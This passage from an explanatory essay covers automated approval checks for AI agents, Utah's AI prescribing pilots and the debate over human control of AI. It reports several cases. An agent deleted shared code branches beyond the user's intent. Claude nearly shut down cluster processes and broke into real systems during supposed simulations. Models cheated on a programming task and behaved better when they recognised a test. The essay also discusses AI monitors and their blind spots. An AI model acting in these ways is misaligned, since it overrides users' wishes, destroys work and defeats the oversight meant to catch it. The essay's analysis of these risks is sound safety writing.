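1. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
2. For other actions, the checking model gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is no, the model examines the action again at length.
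4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to turn to the user.

The second look reduced the share of harmless actions that were blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Anthropic had only 52 such dangerous actions to test, so the true rate with the second look could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic wrote that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the testers' results suggest that few people stay that careful for long.

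Users were running the automated check by May 2026, and on 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscriptions. The check replaced the person as the usual approver within a few months of its first use, whereas the same change took about two decades for operators of large office lifts.

### Fewer approvals, in better places

Software has an advantage over aircraft and cars because people can often log an agent's actions, rehearse them on a copy and reverse them. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can easily undo a bad edit if someone notices it. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a simulation.

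At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need consent for only about four. Asking less often should help people pay attention, but even fresh testers caught only 17 per cent.

The remaining irreversible actions can be serious. Inside Anthropic, the automated check stopped Claude from shutting down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and deleting training jobs running on hundreds of processors. People could have used a log to find out what happened, but not to restore the work. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

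Users are also more critical of plans than of single commands. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. A user may reject a safe plan because they want something else, and an automated check has no access to that preference. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete the shared copies on a server, but the user may have meant only the local ones. A plan that listed the branches would have exposed the misunderstanding before any deletion.

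### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Because a harmful prescription can't be undone the way a software change can, the state is reducing doctors' review in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

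The number of reviews determines which error rates the doctors can detect. If a proportion p of prescriptions contains a serious error, the chance that n reviewed prescriptions include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column assumes a weekly sample of 50, an invented figure.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of at least one in the first 100 | Chance of at least one in the first 500 | Average wait for one in the weekly sample |
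|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 2 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 20 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | Almost 4 years |

By the formula for driverless test mileage, 100 prescriptions without an error would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, and 500 would lower that limit to 0.6 per cent. If the reviewing doctors notice only half of the errors, 500 reviews provide as much evidence as 250 perfect ones, and the limit rises to 1.2 per cent. That may be good enough for acne creams, because the short list keeps most mistakes mild, but it would not be for drugs that can kill.

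In Utah's older pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic has since January 2026 been processing renewals of 192 medicines for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. But *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a review of 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10 per cent. Counting by class is stricter, because an AI that is reliable with blood-pressure tablets may still be unreliable with antidepressants.

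In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The 9 per cent disagreement rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two doctors would disagree about the same patients. A better test would have doctors decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that automation bias could not affect their decisions. The state has started an independent review.

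The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement late. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the safeguards and promised to involve the board more closely. When Fierce Healthcare reported the results, the pilot was still in its first stage, with doctors in the loop.

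### How agents differ from older automation

Withdrawing human control in stages worked for rockets and driverless taxis because engineers could assume that the machine would keep behaving as it had during the trial. That assumption is weaker for AI agents, partly because most have no fixed operating domain. Waymo's cars stay on mapped roads and Nolla's AI handles only acne, but the same programming agent may correct a spelling mistake and then rebuild a customer database. Its record of correcting spelling is weak evidence that it will rebuild the database correctly.

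Agents also change with each release. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described by its author as very tentative, that gave two successive Claude models a programming task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.1 took the forbidden shortcut in 57 per cent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 per cent. When the instructions added that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, at 53 per cent, but Fable 5.2's fell to 7 per cent.

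If this result holds more widely, a trial could underestimate the rate of cheating about fivefold. A rocket's destruct computer makes the same calculation whether or not an officer is watching, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that some models often consider that they may be being tested. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 per cent of cases in one evaluation.

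Anthropic's audit found signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

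Another difference is the volume of work. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for further cases in about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the selected transcripts. A complete log may therefore contain work that no person has read. An earlier, narrower search had missed a January incident that was found only in August.

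Developers respond by having one AI monitor another, as Claude Code's automated check does. Two similar models may share a blind spot, which is also a problem with redundant flight computers. Monitoring also depends on agents leaving readable evidence of what they are doing and why. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's findings, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

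### Should people always keep control?

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the four guardrails of the "Manchester Compact" he wants the G20 countries to adopt. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers and beneficial use.

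In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

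Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) explains that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Amodei also accused rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and on another occasion that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

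These positions are closer than they seem, because none of them requires a person to approve each action. Burnham's first guardrail, for example, describes a veto. The positions differ mainly on the outermost loops, in which people set goals and can take authority back.

Supporters of a handover to AI argue by analogy with driverless cars, saying that people should stop driving once the cars have a better safety record. This is reasonable for a single task, and Waymo's injury record supports it. But Waymo built that record in a limited operating domain, under regulators who could suspend its permits. An AI that distributed a country's resources would start without such a record, and people might be unable to remove it if it did badly.

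AI development is the nearest practical case, with Claude writing more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Amodei and Burnham both warn against letting AI build its successors without human supervision. That supervision needs people who can tell when something is going wrong, but the AI Security Institute says the present methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).
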